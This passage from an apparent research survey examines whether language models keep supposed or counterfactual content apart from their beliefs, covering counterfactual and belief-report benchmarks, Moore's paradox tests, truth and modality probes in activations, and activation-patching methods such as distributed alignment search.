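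Belief bias is not strong evidence against a separate workspace. Nichols and Stich devised the account for people, who show the bias too. A model that denies that the metal cups would float may have failed to remove a conflicting belief about metal, which is the UpDater's function. Or it may have judged whether the conclusion is true instead of whether it follows. In either case, the model's beliefs have affected its reasoning from the premise, but containment only requires that the premise not change the model's beliefs.

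Models also have trouble revising a conclusion when new information conflicts with their prior beliefs. *DERELAB* (2026) found statistically significant confirmation bias in 17 of 19 combinations of model and reasoning type. The bias was usually larger for rules with exceptions, such as "birds fly", than for properties that things inherit from their category. Letting Qwen3-32B reason at length before answering suppressed the bias. If the UpDater both revises beliefs and prepares suppositions, as Nichols and Stich propose, a system that revises beliefs badly should also have trouble preparing suppositions. Nobody appears to have checked whether the same models fail at both.

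### Counterfactual conditionals

In *Counterfactual reasoning*, Li, Yu and Ettinger (2023) tested five models that predate ChatGPT. In their first experiment, they gave each model a sentence saying that if cats were vegetarians, people would love them, followed by the start of a sentence about what families would feed cats. They then compared the probabilities the model gave to "cabbages", which fits the counterfactual, and "fish". On about 10,700 machine-generated items of this kind, GPT-3 gave the word that fits the counterfactual the higher probability 71.3% of the time. This fell to 14.7% without the first sentence, and to 2.5% when the first sentence said instead that cats are carnivores. With the counterfactual, the figures for the other four models ranged from 34% to 67%.

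The word "vegetarians" might make "cabbages" more likely wherever it appears, so GPT-3's apparent reasoning from a premise it rejects might not be reasoning at all. The second experiment therefore keeps the counterfactual but begins the next sentence with "In reality", which makes "fish" the right answer. This is the same test as asking for the cup's real colour after supposing that it is red. GPT-3's preference for the counterfactual word fell to 28.0%. In the other models it changed by less than nine points, and in BERT it rose. GPT-3 did much worse on a small set of items from earlier psychology experiments, where its preference fell only from 68.8% to 56.2%.

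The third experiment replaces "cats" with "pets", so that general knowledge no longer determines what they eat. "If the pets were vegetarians" suggests that they are not, so a model that follows the grammar should prefer "fish" when the next sentence says what people actually feed them. After "Because the pets are vegetarians", it should prefer "cabbages".

| Model | "Fish" preferred, no earlier sentence | After "If the pets were vegetarians…" | After "Because the pets are vegetarians…" |
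|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 72.6% | 35.8% | 32.2% |
| BERT | 71.5% | 53.0% | 53.0% |
| RoBERTa | 72.5% | 35.7% | 31.3% |
| MPNet | 68.5% | 41.4% | 32.3% |
| GPT-3 | 73.8% | 47.6% | 32.2% |

The middle column should be at least as high as the first, but in every model it is far lower. For BERT, supposing that the pets were vegetarians had exactly the same effect as asserting it. For GPT-3, the assertion lowered the preference for "fish" by 42 points and the supposition by 26, so "if" cancelled a little over a third of the effect. The low values could equally be due to a failure of containment or to word association. The experiment cannot separate the two because it has no text that mentions vegetarians without supposing or asserting anything about the pets.

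Li and colleagues found that the models followed counterfactuals more strongly on items where their knowledge of the real world was stronger. This seems to count against the idea that a supposition is only a low credence, which implies that a supposition should have less influence the more firmly a model rejects it. They suggest the effect could arise simply because familiar facts also appear more often in counterfactual sentences in the training data.

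Models have improved greatly since then, and recent tests are much more demanding. In *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) put 220 open-ended questions to six models, such as "What if smartphones had never been widely adopted?" Since these questions have no single right answer, another model, GPT-5.4, breaks each response into claims and the causal links between them. Half the score is the share of those links that the response's own text supports. The other half is a rating on criteria written for each question, which include staying faithful to the premise. GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 64.62 out of 100, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.11, and GLM-5.1 came last at 51.99.

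GPT-5.5's 65% does not measure how often it reasons from the premise, because a response also loses marks for skipping a mechanism or speculating too confidently. The judge also comes from the same developer as the winner. Wang and colleagues list "premise drift" among the models' persistent faults. If a model begins a response by supposing a world without smartphones and later relies on them, it has dropped the supposition too early, which would count against the account's prediction that suppositions persist. But long answers about history and technology leave room for many other mistakes. Running the "In reality" control on the same six models would be cheaper and tell us more about supposition.

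### Telling a user's belief from a fact

A sentence that reports a belief also contains a claim without asserting it. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur et al., 2024) introduced KaBLE, a benchmark of 13,000 questions in 13 tasks, to test whether models distinguish such claims from facts. In one task, a user writes "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" and the model chooses between yes, no and undeterminable. The correct answer is yes whether or not X is true. The 15 models tested confirmed the belief 92.1% of the time when X was true and 54.4% of the time when it was false.

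The journal version covered 24 models. According to a Nature Asia press release, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), models from GPT-4o onwards were on average 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a false first-person belief than a true one. For beliefs attributed to a third person ("Mary believes that…"), accuracy fell by only 1.6%. So the newer models could represent a false claim as something someone believes, and their trouble with "I believe" needs another explanation.

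In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) gave the first-person task to ten open-weight models, replacing "believe" with 17 other expressions in turn. Accuracy was higher on true claims than on false ones by 28 points for "believe", 50 for "vaguely remember" and 49 for "am certain". For "seriously doubt", it was 14 points lower on true claims. Fact-checking would produce this reversal, because the model tends to answer "no" when the user is mistaken, whether the user believes a false claim or doubts a true one.

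The models' written reasoning fits this explanation. One user supposed that Pope Urban III had called the First Crusade to free the Holy Land from Buddhist rule. Gemma 3 12B pointed out the errors and concluded that the user did not suppose it. In a sample of 9,000 responses, 43% checked the facts. On false claims, these responses were right 25.1% of the time, compared with 75.8% for the rest. This is only a correlation, so the researchers also told the models that the job was not fact-checking, which raised accuracy on false claims from 48.3% to 80.7% for four expressions of belief. Telling the models to check the facts instead lowered it to 37.2%.

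Results differed widely between models. Llama 3.3 70B confirmed 93% of false beliefs without help. Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B, a newer model, confirmed only 33%, but this rose to 96% with the instruction, so it evidently had the information it needed and was answering a different question. Nguyen and Salim also weakened the models' attention to the claim during answering. This raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on false beliefs from 59% to 71% and barely affected its ability to judge the claims themselves, but it did little or nothing in the other nine models. They tested no closed frontier models, so the current size of the gap in those models is unknown.

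KaBLE tests how models handle belief reports. Nguyen and Salim added "I suppose" versions, but these do not test supposition, because "I suppose that's right" expresses a tentative belief rather than a premise to reason from. The benchmark is still useful as a warning about how to interpret failures, because a model may represent a claim as merely believed and still give an answer that depends on whether the claim is true.

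Stories about other people's false beliefs avoid some of this confusion because the question is plainly about the character. A study in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2026) asked models where a character would look for an object that had moved from a blue container to a red one without her knowledge. GPT-5 gave the blue container close to 100%, even when the story revealed the object's location. GPT-4o gave it 43% when the story did not reveal the location and about 77% when it did, an increase that is hard to explain.

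Smaller models are less reliable. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) tested 41 open-weight models and found that only 34% were sensitive to what a character could know. Both people and models were more likely to attribute a false belief after "John thinks" than after "John looks in the", so their responses depended partly on the verb.

### Moore's paradox

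The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" sounds absurd, although it could easily be true of someone who doesn't know it is raining. The usual explanation is that speakers who assert something present themselves as believing it, and here the speaker then denies that belief. Reading the sentence aloud from a worksheet isn't absurd, because it doesn't commit the reader to anything.

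Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested this on eleven open-weight models and Claude Haiku 5.5. When asked whether such a sentence made sense, the models overall ranked it between an ordinary sentence and a contradiction, as people do. When the speaker was reading the first half from a worksheet, acceptance rose by 53 points with reasoning switched on and 40 with it off. The classroom setting changed acceptance of ordinary sentences by only 6 and 15 points. The models were responding to whether a proposition was asserted, a distinction Geach thought any account of meaning had to respect.

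The researchers then asked what the models expect a speaker to say. They collected the models' own explanations of why Robin might have said various things, and grouped them into twelve states. With "the gate is closed" as the proposition, the states are these:

| State | The gate is | Robin's evidence | Robin believes it is | What Robin is doing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | closed | it looked closed | closed | asserting |
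| 2 | closed | none | no view | asserting |
| 3 | closed | it looked closed | open, because of a feeling | asserting |
| 4 | open | it looked open, though her notes say closed | open | reading her notes aloud |
| 5 | open | it looked open | open | asserting |
| 6 | closed | it looked closed from one side only | no view | asserting |
| 7 | closed | it looked closed | open, for no stated reason | asserting |
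| 8 | closed | a sign she distrusts says closed | no view | asserting |
| 9 | closed | mixed, and she finds closed more likely | open | asserting |
| 10 | closed | mixed, and she finds open more likely | open | asserting |
| 11 | closed | it looked closed | closed | teasing a worried friend |
| 12 | closed | it looked closed | closed | misspeaking from exhaustion |

In each state Robin can say that the gate is closed, that it isn't, that she doesn't know, or that it is closed but she doesn't believe it. The model rates from 0 to 10 how likely she is to say each of these. Dividing each rating by the sum of the four turns them into proportions:

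S(u | s) = r(u, s) / Σ r(u′, s)

where r(u, s) is the rating for utterance u in state s. The researchers averaged these over 50 propositions and set a threshold for each model to decide which utterances it considered possible. They compared the results with four candidate speakers:

- A literal speaker may say anything true.
- A second speaker may also say false things when she isn't asserting, as in states 4, 11 and 12.
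- A justification speaker follows the second speaker's rule for those states, but otherwise asserts only what her evidence supports.
- A belief speaker does the same, except that she asserts only what she believes.

State 3 most clearly separates the justification speaker from the belief speaker, because Robin has seen that the gate is closed but believes that it is open. A justification speaker could say that it is closed, while a belief speaker would say that it isn't. With reasoning on, Qwen3.5-4B gave 64% to "it isn't closed" and 5% to "it is closed". Every model treated the denial as something Robin might say, except one small model whose result was unclear with reasoning off. Across all the states, the Qwen, Gemma and Claude models matched the belief speaker best, while the K2 models, when reasoning, matched both equally well. So most of the models predict that a speaker will assert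 what she believes even against her evidence.

This finding is about how the models represent Robin. The text states what Robin believes, and the model predicts what someone in that position would say. The experiment didn't measure whether the model itself believes the gate is closed, or whether its own assertions follow its beliefs. A model could apply the belief norm to Robin but break it in its own answers, for example while playing a character.

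The models' answers about Robin are not entirely consistent either. When the researchers reversed the question and asked which states Robin might be in if she said the paradoxical sentence, the models often picked states in which they had ruled that sentence out. The rate of such errors with reasoning on was 27% to 58%, depending on the model family, and was higher than with reasoning off. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models know the paradox as a fact about sentences and don't derive it from what assertion requires. Moore's name appears in more than 89% of the reasoning texts from Qwen and Claude, though the researchers caution that such texts may not reflect how a model reached its answer.

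A variant would bear more directly on supposition. As Zheng and colleagues note, a person can suppose without absurdity that it is raining and that she doesn't believe it is. A model that treated supposing as a kind of believing should treat supposing this as just as odd as asserting it.

### Three ways to answer correctly about the cup

Several mechanisms could produce a correct answer about a supposed case. For example, a model receives the prompt "In reality the cup is blue. Suppose the cup were red. Blue cups go to Anna and red cups go to Ben." It answers that the supposed cup goes to Ben and the real one goes to Anna.

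A system with a separate workspace could do this by putting *the cup is red* into the workspace, copying in the sorting rule and inferring that Ben gets the cup. For the real cup, it would apply the same rule to its beliefs. A second system might keep everything in one store, tag each entry, such as *blue, real* and *red, supposed*, and use the question to select the tag to look for. A third might store nothing about the cup. When asked about the supposed case, it would find the colour word after "Suppose", find the same word in the sorting rule, and copy the name that comes next. When asked about the real case, it would do the same with the colour word after "In reality". This system would give the same answers as the other two without ever representing a red cup.

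Researchers can make copying harder by describing the supposed colour without naming it. If the text says "Suppose the cup were the colour of a ripe tomato", the word "red" appears only in the rule, so a system that matches words can't connect the supposition to the rule. Errors can also help researchers detect copying. A copying system should do worse when the text repeats "blue" just before a question about the supposed cup, and Li and colleagues did find that GPT-3's answers depended on how far the cue word was from the word it had to predict.

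None of this evidence shows whether a model uses a workspace or a tagged store. Either could work out what colour a ripe tomato is, and either could wrongly call the real cup red, because supposed content leaks out of the workspace or because a tag gets lost. Nichols and Stich would regard many tagged stores as their own theory in another notation, so part of the difference may not matter. To find out whether a model has a general mark for supposed content, researchers have to look for one in its activations, remove it during a run, and see whether the model starts sending the real cup to Ben.

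## Probe studies of truth, possibility and uncertainty

If a model distinguishes what it accepts from what it only considers, its activations should encode which statements it accepts, and the obvious first step is to check whether they encode truth. A model supposing that a blue cup is red would then represent "the cup is red" as false while still reasoning from it. Researchers have found directions in activation space that separate true statements from false ones, sometimes almost perfectly. Most of the tests use plain assertions, but a few vary the text before the statement, and these are more useful for understanding supposition.

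### How to find a truth direction

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, gave the method its standard form. They ran simple statements such as "The city of Chicago is in Canada" through Meta's LLaMA-2 models and recorded the activation at the full stop. They chose this position by patching, which meant copying activations from a prompt about Toronto into an otherwise identical prompt about Chicago. This pushed the model towards calling the Chicago statement true when they copied activations at the city's name, at the end of the statement, or just before the answer. The end of the statement is the same in both prompts, so the activation there probably carries information about the statement as a whole.

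The truth direction is the average activation of the true statements minus the average activation of the false ones:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

To score a new statement, one subtracts the overall average from its activation, which leaves a vector h, and computes

p(h) = σ(θ·h), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

For example, a model's activations might have only two coordinates. A true statement adds 2 to the first coordinate, and a false one subtracts 2. Mentioning a European city adds 1 to both coordinates, and mentioning any other city subtracts 1 from both.

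| Statement | Activation h | θ·h | Truth score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | (3, 1) | 12 | above 0.99 |
| Tokyo is in Japan | (1, −1) | 4 | 0.98 |
| Rome is in Canada | (−1, 1) | −4 | 0.02 |
| Lima is in Egypt | (−3, −1) | −12 | below 0.01 |

The activations for the true statements average (2, 0) and those for the false ones average (−2, 0), so θ, the difference, is (4, 0). Adding θ to the activation for "Rome is in Canada" gives (3, 1), the same activation that a true statement about a European city produces.

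Logistic regression, a more common way to fit a probe, would find a direction proportional to (1, −1), because this leaves the widest gap between the two groups. This direction also classifies all four statements correctly. But moving the average false statement to the true side along it means adding (2, −2). This turns the Rome activation into (1, −1), which represents a true statement about a city outside Europe, so the intervention changes the topic as well as the truth value.

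Something similar may happen in real models. Marks and Tegmark found directions from statements about cities and their negations, then added them to the model's activations as it processed false statements about the meanings of Spanish words. In LLaMA-2-13B, adding the difference-of-means direction closed 85% of the gap between the model's verdicts on false and true statements. The logistic regression direction closed only 33%, although the two kinds of probe classified the Spanish statements about equally well. Probes also transferred between subjects. In the 13B and 70B models, those trained only on comparisons of numbers classified the Spanish statements with over 95% accuracy. So the direction does fairly well on two of Herrmann and Levinstein's standards, uniformity and use.

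How uniformly a model represents truth across different kinds of statements seems to depend on the model's size. In LLaMA-2-13B, true and false statements of the form "x is larger than y" separated in the opposite direction from those of the form "x is smaller than y". In the 70B model, both kinds separated along a common direction.

### Truth or likely text

A language model learns by predicting text, so a truth direction might only separate likely text from unlikely text. For plain statements about cities, a statement's truth and the probability LLaMA-2-70B gave it had a correlation of 0.85. For negated statements the correlation was −0.63, because the model gives "France" the highest probability of any country to follow "The city of Paris is not in". Marks and Tegmark also trained probes on nonfactual text to distinguish passages ending in the most likely token from those ending in the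 hundredth most likely. These probes did worse than chance on some of the sets where true statements were not the more probable ones. A truth probe must therefore be detecting something besides the probability of the text.

The interventions are harder to interpret. The difference-of-means direction from the nonfactual text closed 70% of the gap for false statements in LLaMA-2-13B, nearly as much as the direction from the cities dataset. Marks and Tegmark suggest this worked because truth and probability had a correlation of 0.95 for the Spanish statements, but they leave the question open. They also point out that all their statements were uncontroversial, so the direction could represent what people commonly believe instead of what is true.

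Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, offer one explanation of where truth directions come from. They trained a one-layer toy model on data in which true statements tended to appear with other true statements and false with false, so telling the two apart helped the model predict what came next. The model first memorised individual facts and only later learned to separate true from false along a line. Experiments on pretrained models gave results consistent with this explanation.

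If large models acquire truth directions in this way, the directions may partly reflect how reliable the surrounding text is. Suppositions would then be a difficult case, because a perfectly reliable text can include false suppositions.

### How a premise moves the truth score

Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, tested how a probe's truth score for a statement changes when a related premise comes first. One dataset describes pictures that the model can't see. For example, the text says that "Four children are playing in some water" is a correct description of a picture, and the probe then scores the claim that the children are wet. The other dataset uses school science questions, with a premise such as "New York is located in the northern hemisphere" before a right or wrong answer about when New York's days are shortest. In some versions,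 the text calls the premises incorrect instead.

The scores below come from difference-of-means probes on Llama2-7b. The researchers trained these probes on texts whose premises were called correct. With no premise, the average score was about 0.5 in both datasets.

| Dataset | Statement | Score when premises are called correct | Score when premises are called incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | Follows from the premises | 0.86 | 0.52 |
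| Science questions | Conflicts with the premises | 0.16 | 0.49 |
| Picture descriptions | Follows from the premise | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Picture descriptions | Conflicts with the premise | 0.16 | 0.23 |

On the science questions, calling the premises incorrect removed almost all of the difference in score between right and wrong answers. The score on these questions therefore depended on how the text described the premises. The premises were facts about the world, so a model that relied on its own opinion of them would have ignored the word "incorrect".

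On the picture descriptions, "incorrect" made little difference. After reading that it was wrong to describe the picture as children playing in water, the model still gave a high score to claims like "the children are wet". One possible reason is that the right label in this dataset can often be guessed from the statement's wording. But Schouten and colleagues also compared each statement's score with its score when no premise came first. On that measure, a premise called incorrect moved the score in the same direction as a premise called correct, and about three quarters as far. This resembles Spinoza's view that content brings assent unless something cancels it. The probe may also have been responding to a similarity in meaning between premise and statement, which the word "incorrect" doesn't change.

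Irrelevant premises also moved these probes' scores. An unrelated premise had 61% as large an effect as the relevant one on the science questions and 73% as large on the pictures. Replacing the premise with random characters still had about half the effect. So if a supposition about a red cup slightly raised the truth score of "the real cup is red", that would be poor evidence that containment had failed, because an unrelated sentence about the weather might raise the score just as much.

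Schouten and colleagues also intervened on the premises. In Llama2-13b, they moved the activations of affirmed premises backwards along the truth direction, to make the model treat them as less true. Probe scores fell for statements that followed from the premises and rose for statements that conflicted with them, as expected if the model used the premise's position on this direction to place the next statement. The largest change was about ten percentage points, so other information must have contributed too. The experiment did not show whether the model's answers changed. They may not have, because Tiwari and colleagues found in Gemma that a truth probe can draw partly on features that hardly affect the answer.

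### Negation, compound statements and passages

Early truth probes often failed on sentences containing "not". Levinstein and Herrmann blamed the probes, but Bao, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) that the inconsistency lies in the models. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on their negations. A probe passed on a topic if it ranked true statements above false ones more often than chance.

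The probes did better than chance on none of the six topics with Llama-2-7B, on four with Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, on five with Llama-3.1-70B, and on all six with the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-70B. Beating chance is a weak standard, but simple and complex probes did about equally well on the stronger models, which supports the view that the model matters more than the probe. When Bao and colleagues replaced Llama-3.1-8B's weights with random ones, the probes fell from perfect ranking to roughly chance, so the probes had not created the truth direction.

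In the trained Llama-3.1-8B, probes that had seen only single statements also worked on pairs joined by "and" or "or", with better results for "and" on half the topics. They also worked on question answering. When the prompt contained five worked examples, giving three of them wrong answers made little difference. This may not count against the idea that the direction records how reliable the text is, because the main measure compares how right and wrong answers rank and would not show a drop that affected all the scores equally.

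Bao and colleagues then tested the probes on information given in the prompt. The probes could separate right from wrong answers about a passage, and accurate from inaccurate summaries of a news article. The passages in such datasets are mostly accurate, so a probe that relied only on the model's general knowledge could do well on many of the questions. The summaries are better evidence, because a model is less likely to know the details of an article before reading it.

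None of these experiments used a supposition, but one could help show what a probe's direction represents. In the cup example, a model reads "In reality the cup is blue. Suppose the cup were red", and a probe scores "the cup is red". If the direction represents truth, the score should be low. If it represents plausibility, "the cup is red" and "the cup is blue" should score about the same, since both are ordinary colours for a cup. If it represents truth given the context, the score should be high while the text continues the supposition and fall once the text returns to reality.

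Schouten and colleagues' results on science questions fit the last possibility best, although irrelevant premises also affect the score, so it doesn't measure any one property alone. A direction for truth given the context would give the account some support, because the same representation would serve supposed and real facts, as a shared format requires. But that direction couldn't distinguish supposed facts from real ones. "The cup is red" would score high in the supposed case and "the cup is blue" would score high in the real one, so something else in the model would have to indicate which case is real. Studies of personas and long conversations also raise the question of whether these scores remain stable as a text continues.

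### Improbable, impossible and inconceivable events

A supposition may be merely unusual or may break the laws of physics, so plausibility needs separate study. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Shades of Zero*, wrote 70 event descriptions with four kinds of ending. For example, "Chilling a drink using" could end in "ice", "snow", "fire" or "yesterday". They asked 149 people to sort the events into categories, with the last kind labelled "nonsense", and another 50 to rate how likely each event was from 0 to 100.

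| Category | Example ending | Responses matching the category | Mean likelihood rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probable | ice | 96% | 92.2 |
| Improbable | snow | 55% | 45.6 |
| Impossible | fire | 63% | 5.0 |
| Inconceivable | yesterday | 83% | 4.2 |

People mostly separated impossible events from inconceivable ones but gave the two indistinguishable likelihood ratings, so they cannot have been sorting the events by perceived likelihood, at least as these ratings measure it. Hu and colleagues suggest that an inconceivable event may produce something like a type error, which occurs when a computer program applies an operation to the wrong kind of thing, such as taking the square root of a dog.

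They then measured the surprisal of each ending c after its opening p:

S(c | p) = −log P(c | p)

averaged over the ending's tokens. In three sizes of GPT-2 and two of Llama-3, average surprisal rose from probable to improbable to impossible to inconceivable endings. The inconceivable endings contained more common words, which should have lowered their surprisal, so word frequency does not explain the order. A baseline that only counted word sequences, in a corpus of 2.6 trillion tokens, failed to separate the four categories. In OLMo-7B, an open model whose developers published versions from throughout its training, the difference between improbable and impossible events emerged last. Young children also find this distinction hard and tend to call improbable events impossible.

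Surprisal predicted people's likelihood ratings well across all the events, but it varied widely among impossible and inconceivable events, nearly all of which people rated close to zero. Surprisal can also be low for something that could never happen. Hu and colleagues give the example of a wizard plucking a scale from his fire-breathing dragon, where "dragon" is extremely likely to be the next word. A word's probability depends on the story as well as the real world, so it is a poor measure of whether the model treats the event as possible.

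### Directions for possibility

Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, looked for the same categories in activations. They took pairs of sentences that differed only in the ending, such as "Someone baked a cake inside a freezer" and "Someone baked a cake inside a sigh". They subtracted one sentence's activation at the full stop from the other's, then averaged these differences across pairs. They call the result a modal difference vector. Like a truth direction, it is a difference of means, but between two modal categories instead of true and false. They classify a new pair of sentences by checking which one's activation scores higher along the vector.

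They built the vectors from Hu and colleagues' sentences and tested them on three other datasets, using eleven models from the GPT-2, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. The test sentences included new kinds of violation, such as a laptop buying a teacher or someone being born with two wings. In models with at least two billion parameters, the vectors separated the categories at least as well as sentence probability did, and sometimes much better. Results for smaller models were mixed.

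Some pairs were designed so that relying on word association would give the wrong answer. "The scientific research was funded by the microscope" is inconceivable but uses related words, while the same sentence ending in "traveler" is only improbable. Sentence probability was consistently wrong on such pairs, while the vectors performed well.

The distinctions appeared in much the same order across model sizes, layers and stages of training. Models first separated inconceivable events from the rest, then probable events from impossible ones, then probable from improbable, and finally improbable from impossible.

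The vectors also tracked disagreement among people. Lepori and colleagues used each sentence's position along three of the vectors to predict what share of people would put it in each category. Using Gemma-2-9B, they predicted that 9% of people would call it possible to clean a cloud, and 5% did. For staying awake for five days, they predicted 67%, and the actual share was 53%. Predictions from sentence probability differed little between the two cases, at 57% for the cloud and 63% for the five days.

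Some evidence suggests that these vectors affect what a model writes. Gemma-2-2B normally completed "Someone measured the furniture using a" with "tape measure". With the vector for impossible events added, it produced "telescope" and "microscope", and with the vector for inconceivable events, it produced "team" and "word". The effect was weaker in Llama-3.2-3B, which still produced "bat" for a sentence about hitting a ball when the inconceivable vector was added. Average surprisal rose in the expected order in both models, but the comparison was with unsteered text, not with text steered by random vectors of the same size.

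### Why a possible event need not be an entertained one

A modal difference vector describes an event rather than what a thinker does with a proposition, such as entertaining it. Painting a blue cup red is possible whether a text presents it as a fact, as a supposition or as something that didn't happen. If the vector registers only the kind of event, all three texts should get the same score, and the score can't show which text the model has read or whether it has drawn any conclusions from the event.

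A reader can also entertain something impossible. For example, a reader can suppose that fire chills drinks and conclude that the cook in the story should keep the lemonade near the stove, even though fire chilling drinks remains physically impossible. If a model had to mark the event as possible before reasoning about it, that would be closer to changing a belief than to supposing.

Inconceivable events, such as chilling a drink using yesterday, are the most relevant to entertaining, because it is unclear what someone who tried to think about one would be entertaining. Lepori and colleagues found that the direction separating impossible from inconceivable events correlated mainly with human ratings of how easy a sentence is to picture and how much it brings physical objects and places to mind. The direction might reflect whether the model can form a coherent representation of the event.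 But the correlation does not show that the model tries to form one, and people can entertain many abstract propositions that are hard to picture.

These vectors could still help test supposition. A researcher could ask a model to suppose events at different points along them, from chilling a drink with snow to chilling it with fire, and check whether it draws the right conclusions equally reliably in each case. This would test the graded view's prediction that less plausible suppositions have less influence on reasoning. The researcher could also check whether "fire chills drinks" moves towards the possible side after a story says it is true, which would show whether the vector tracks the real world or the world of the text.

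### A probability distribution in the activations

The view that alternatives are low credences has its best support from very small networks. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on sequences from sources with hidden states. One source they use as an illustration has three states. It emits 0, then 1, then a random digit, and repeats. An observer who joins partway through doesn't know which state the source is in, but can give each state a probability and revise the probabilities after every digit. If η is the row of probabilities and the next token is x, the new probabilities are

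η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

Each entry of the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ gives the probability of emitting x while moving from one state to another, and **1** is a column of ones. The denominator is the probability of seeing x, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one. Shai and colleagues call η a belief state. A belief state in this sense includes every state the observer hasn't ruled out, even those it thinks unlikely.

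An observer with no information assigns probabilities (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to the states "about to emit 0", "about to emit 1" and "about to emit a random digit", in that order. After the observer sees 1, these become (1/3, 0, 2/3), and if 0 comes next, they become (1/2, 1/2, 0). An observer who sees 0 and then 1 instead reaches (0, 0, 1), because only one position in the cycle could have produced that sequence. Next-token probabilities alone do not reveal a belief state, since the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 for the observer at the start, the one who saw 1 then 0, and the one who saw 0 then 1, even though the last knows exactly which state the source is in and the first has no idea.

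The main experiment used a different source with three hidden states and three tokens. A perfect observer's belief states, which are its probabilities for the three hidden states, form a fractal when plotted in a triangle. Shai and colleagues fitted a linear map from the network's 64-dimensional activations to these belief states and recovered the same fractal. The map still worked when they fitted it on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. The pattern collapsed to a point when they shuffled which belief state went with which input.

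In a second experiment, the source emitted two random digits followed by a digit that depended on whether the first two matched. This source has 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next token. Shai and colleagues measured how well distances between the network's representations matched distances between ideal belief states, and obtained an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. The R² was only 0.31 for distances between next-token predictions. So the network kept distinctions that made no difference to the next token but could matter later. No single layer contained the full pattern, so the researchers had to combine activations from all the layers to recover it.

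This supports a graded alternative to separate stores for accepted states and states the network is only considering. The network represents the possible states of its source together, with more or less weight on each. But the sources had only three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. A full belief state for natural language would need far more dimensions than a model's activations have, so a model could at best store a compressed version. Shai and colleagues read the probabilities from the activations without changing the activations, and they note that they did not test whether the network computes the probabilities by Bayesian updating. *Constrained Belief Updating and Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, by Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, found that in simple settings the intermediate representations have their own fractal structure, related to but distinct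 from the ideal one. The network's architecture seems to constrain how it updates.

A model with a complete belief state for ordinary text might still need something like a workspace. After "In reality the cup is blue. Suppose the cup were red", the hidden state of the text could be a pair, *real cup blue, supposed cup red*. A model could give that pair a probability near 1 without giving any weight to the real cup being red. The probabilities would be graded, but the separation between real and supposed colours would be built into the states. A single distribution over the colours of one cup would be an alternative to the workspace, but Shai and colleagues' experiments can't show whether a language model has that or the paired states.

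Like conditional probability, the update rule is also undefined when the observer is certain that a supposition is false. After the three-state source has emitted 0 twice, the next digit must be 1, so the rule can't be used to work out what would follow from a third 0. People can still reason about that case, and might conclude that the source had changed or that they had misread a digit.

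## Intervention studies of how real and supposed facts are kept apart

In two preprints released in July 2026, Steele, Wen and Han changed models' activations to investigate how a model picks between real and supposed facts when it answers. Their belief paper uses texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." A probe can read both colours from the model's activations, but it can't show how the model picks one. Anna's belief is not a supposition, but the model must likewise represent a colour for the cup without giving it as the real one. Their mental-spaces paper covers paintings, dreams, hypotheticals, the past and several other contexts.

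Steele and colleagues consider two solutions. The model could store *blue* with a tag that marks it as Anna's belief, much as Leslie's theory of pretence proposes. Or it could store *blue* without specifying whose colour it is, and another mechanism could select a colour when the model is asked a question.

### How Distributed Alignment Search works

Both papers use Distributed Alignment Search (DAS), which *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced and *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) extended to a larger language model. DAS refines patching. Copying a whole activation from one run into another transfers the colour along with everything else the model has computed at that token, so DAS searches for a small part of the activation that carries only the colour.

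The experimenters need two texts. In the recipient text Anna believes the cup is blue, and in the donor text she believes it is red. They run the model on both and record the activation at the same place in each, h for the recipient and h′ for the donor. They then choose a few directions in activation space, each one unit long and at right angles to the others, and write them as the columns of a matrix R. The swap replaces only the part of h that lies along these directions:

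h* = h + RRᵀ(h′ − h)

The recipient run continues from h*, and the experimenters check whether the model now says that Anna thinks the cup is red.

Directions chosen at random are unlikely to isolate the colour, so an optimiser adjusts R over many pairs of texts to make the donor's colour more probable. It minimises

−Σ log p(donor's colour | recipient text, with h* in place of h)

The search changes only R and leaves the model's weights fixed. In the mental-spaces paper, Steele and colleagues adjusted R for about 150 rounds on roughly 160 to 240 texts, then tested the resulting directions on texts not used in the search.

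A toy activation with two coordinates illustrates the benefit of the search. Its component along the slanted direction r = (0.6, 0.8) encodes colour, with a value of 5 for blue and −5 for red. Its component along the perpendicular direction, (0.8, −0.6), encodes something else about the text and is 2 in the recipient and −1 in the donor.

| Activation | Coordinates | Colour | Other information |
|---|---|---|---|
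| Recipient (blue) | (4.6, 2.8) | 5 | 2 |
| Donor (red) | (−3.8, −3.4) | −5 | −1 |
| Recipient with the donor's first coordinate | (−3.8, 2.8) | −0.04 | −4.72 |
| Recipient with the donor's value along r | (−1.4, −5.2) | −5 | 2 |

Copying one coordinate leaves the colour halfway between blue and red and gives the other information a value that neither text had. Swapping the component along r instead changes blue to red and leaves the other information unchanged. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes distributed alignment search (DAS), which makes this kind of swap, as activation patching in a transformed set of coordinates.

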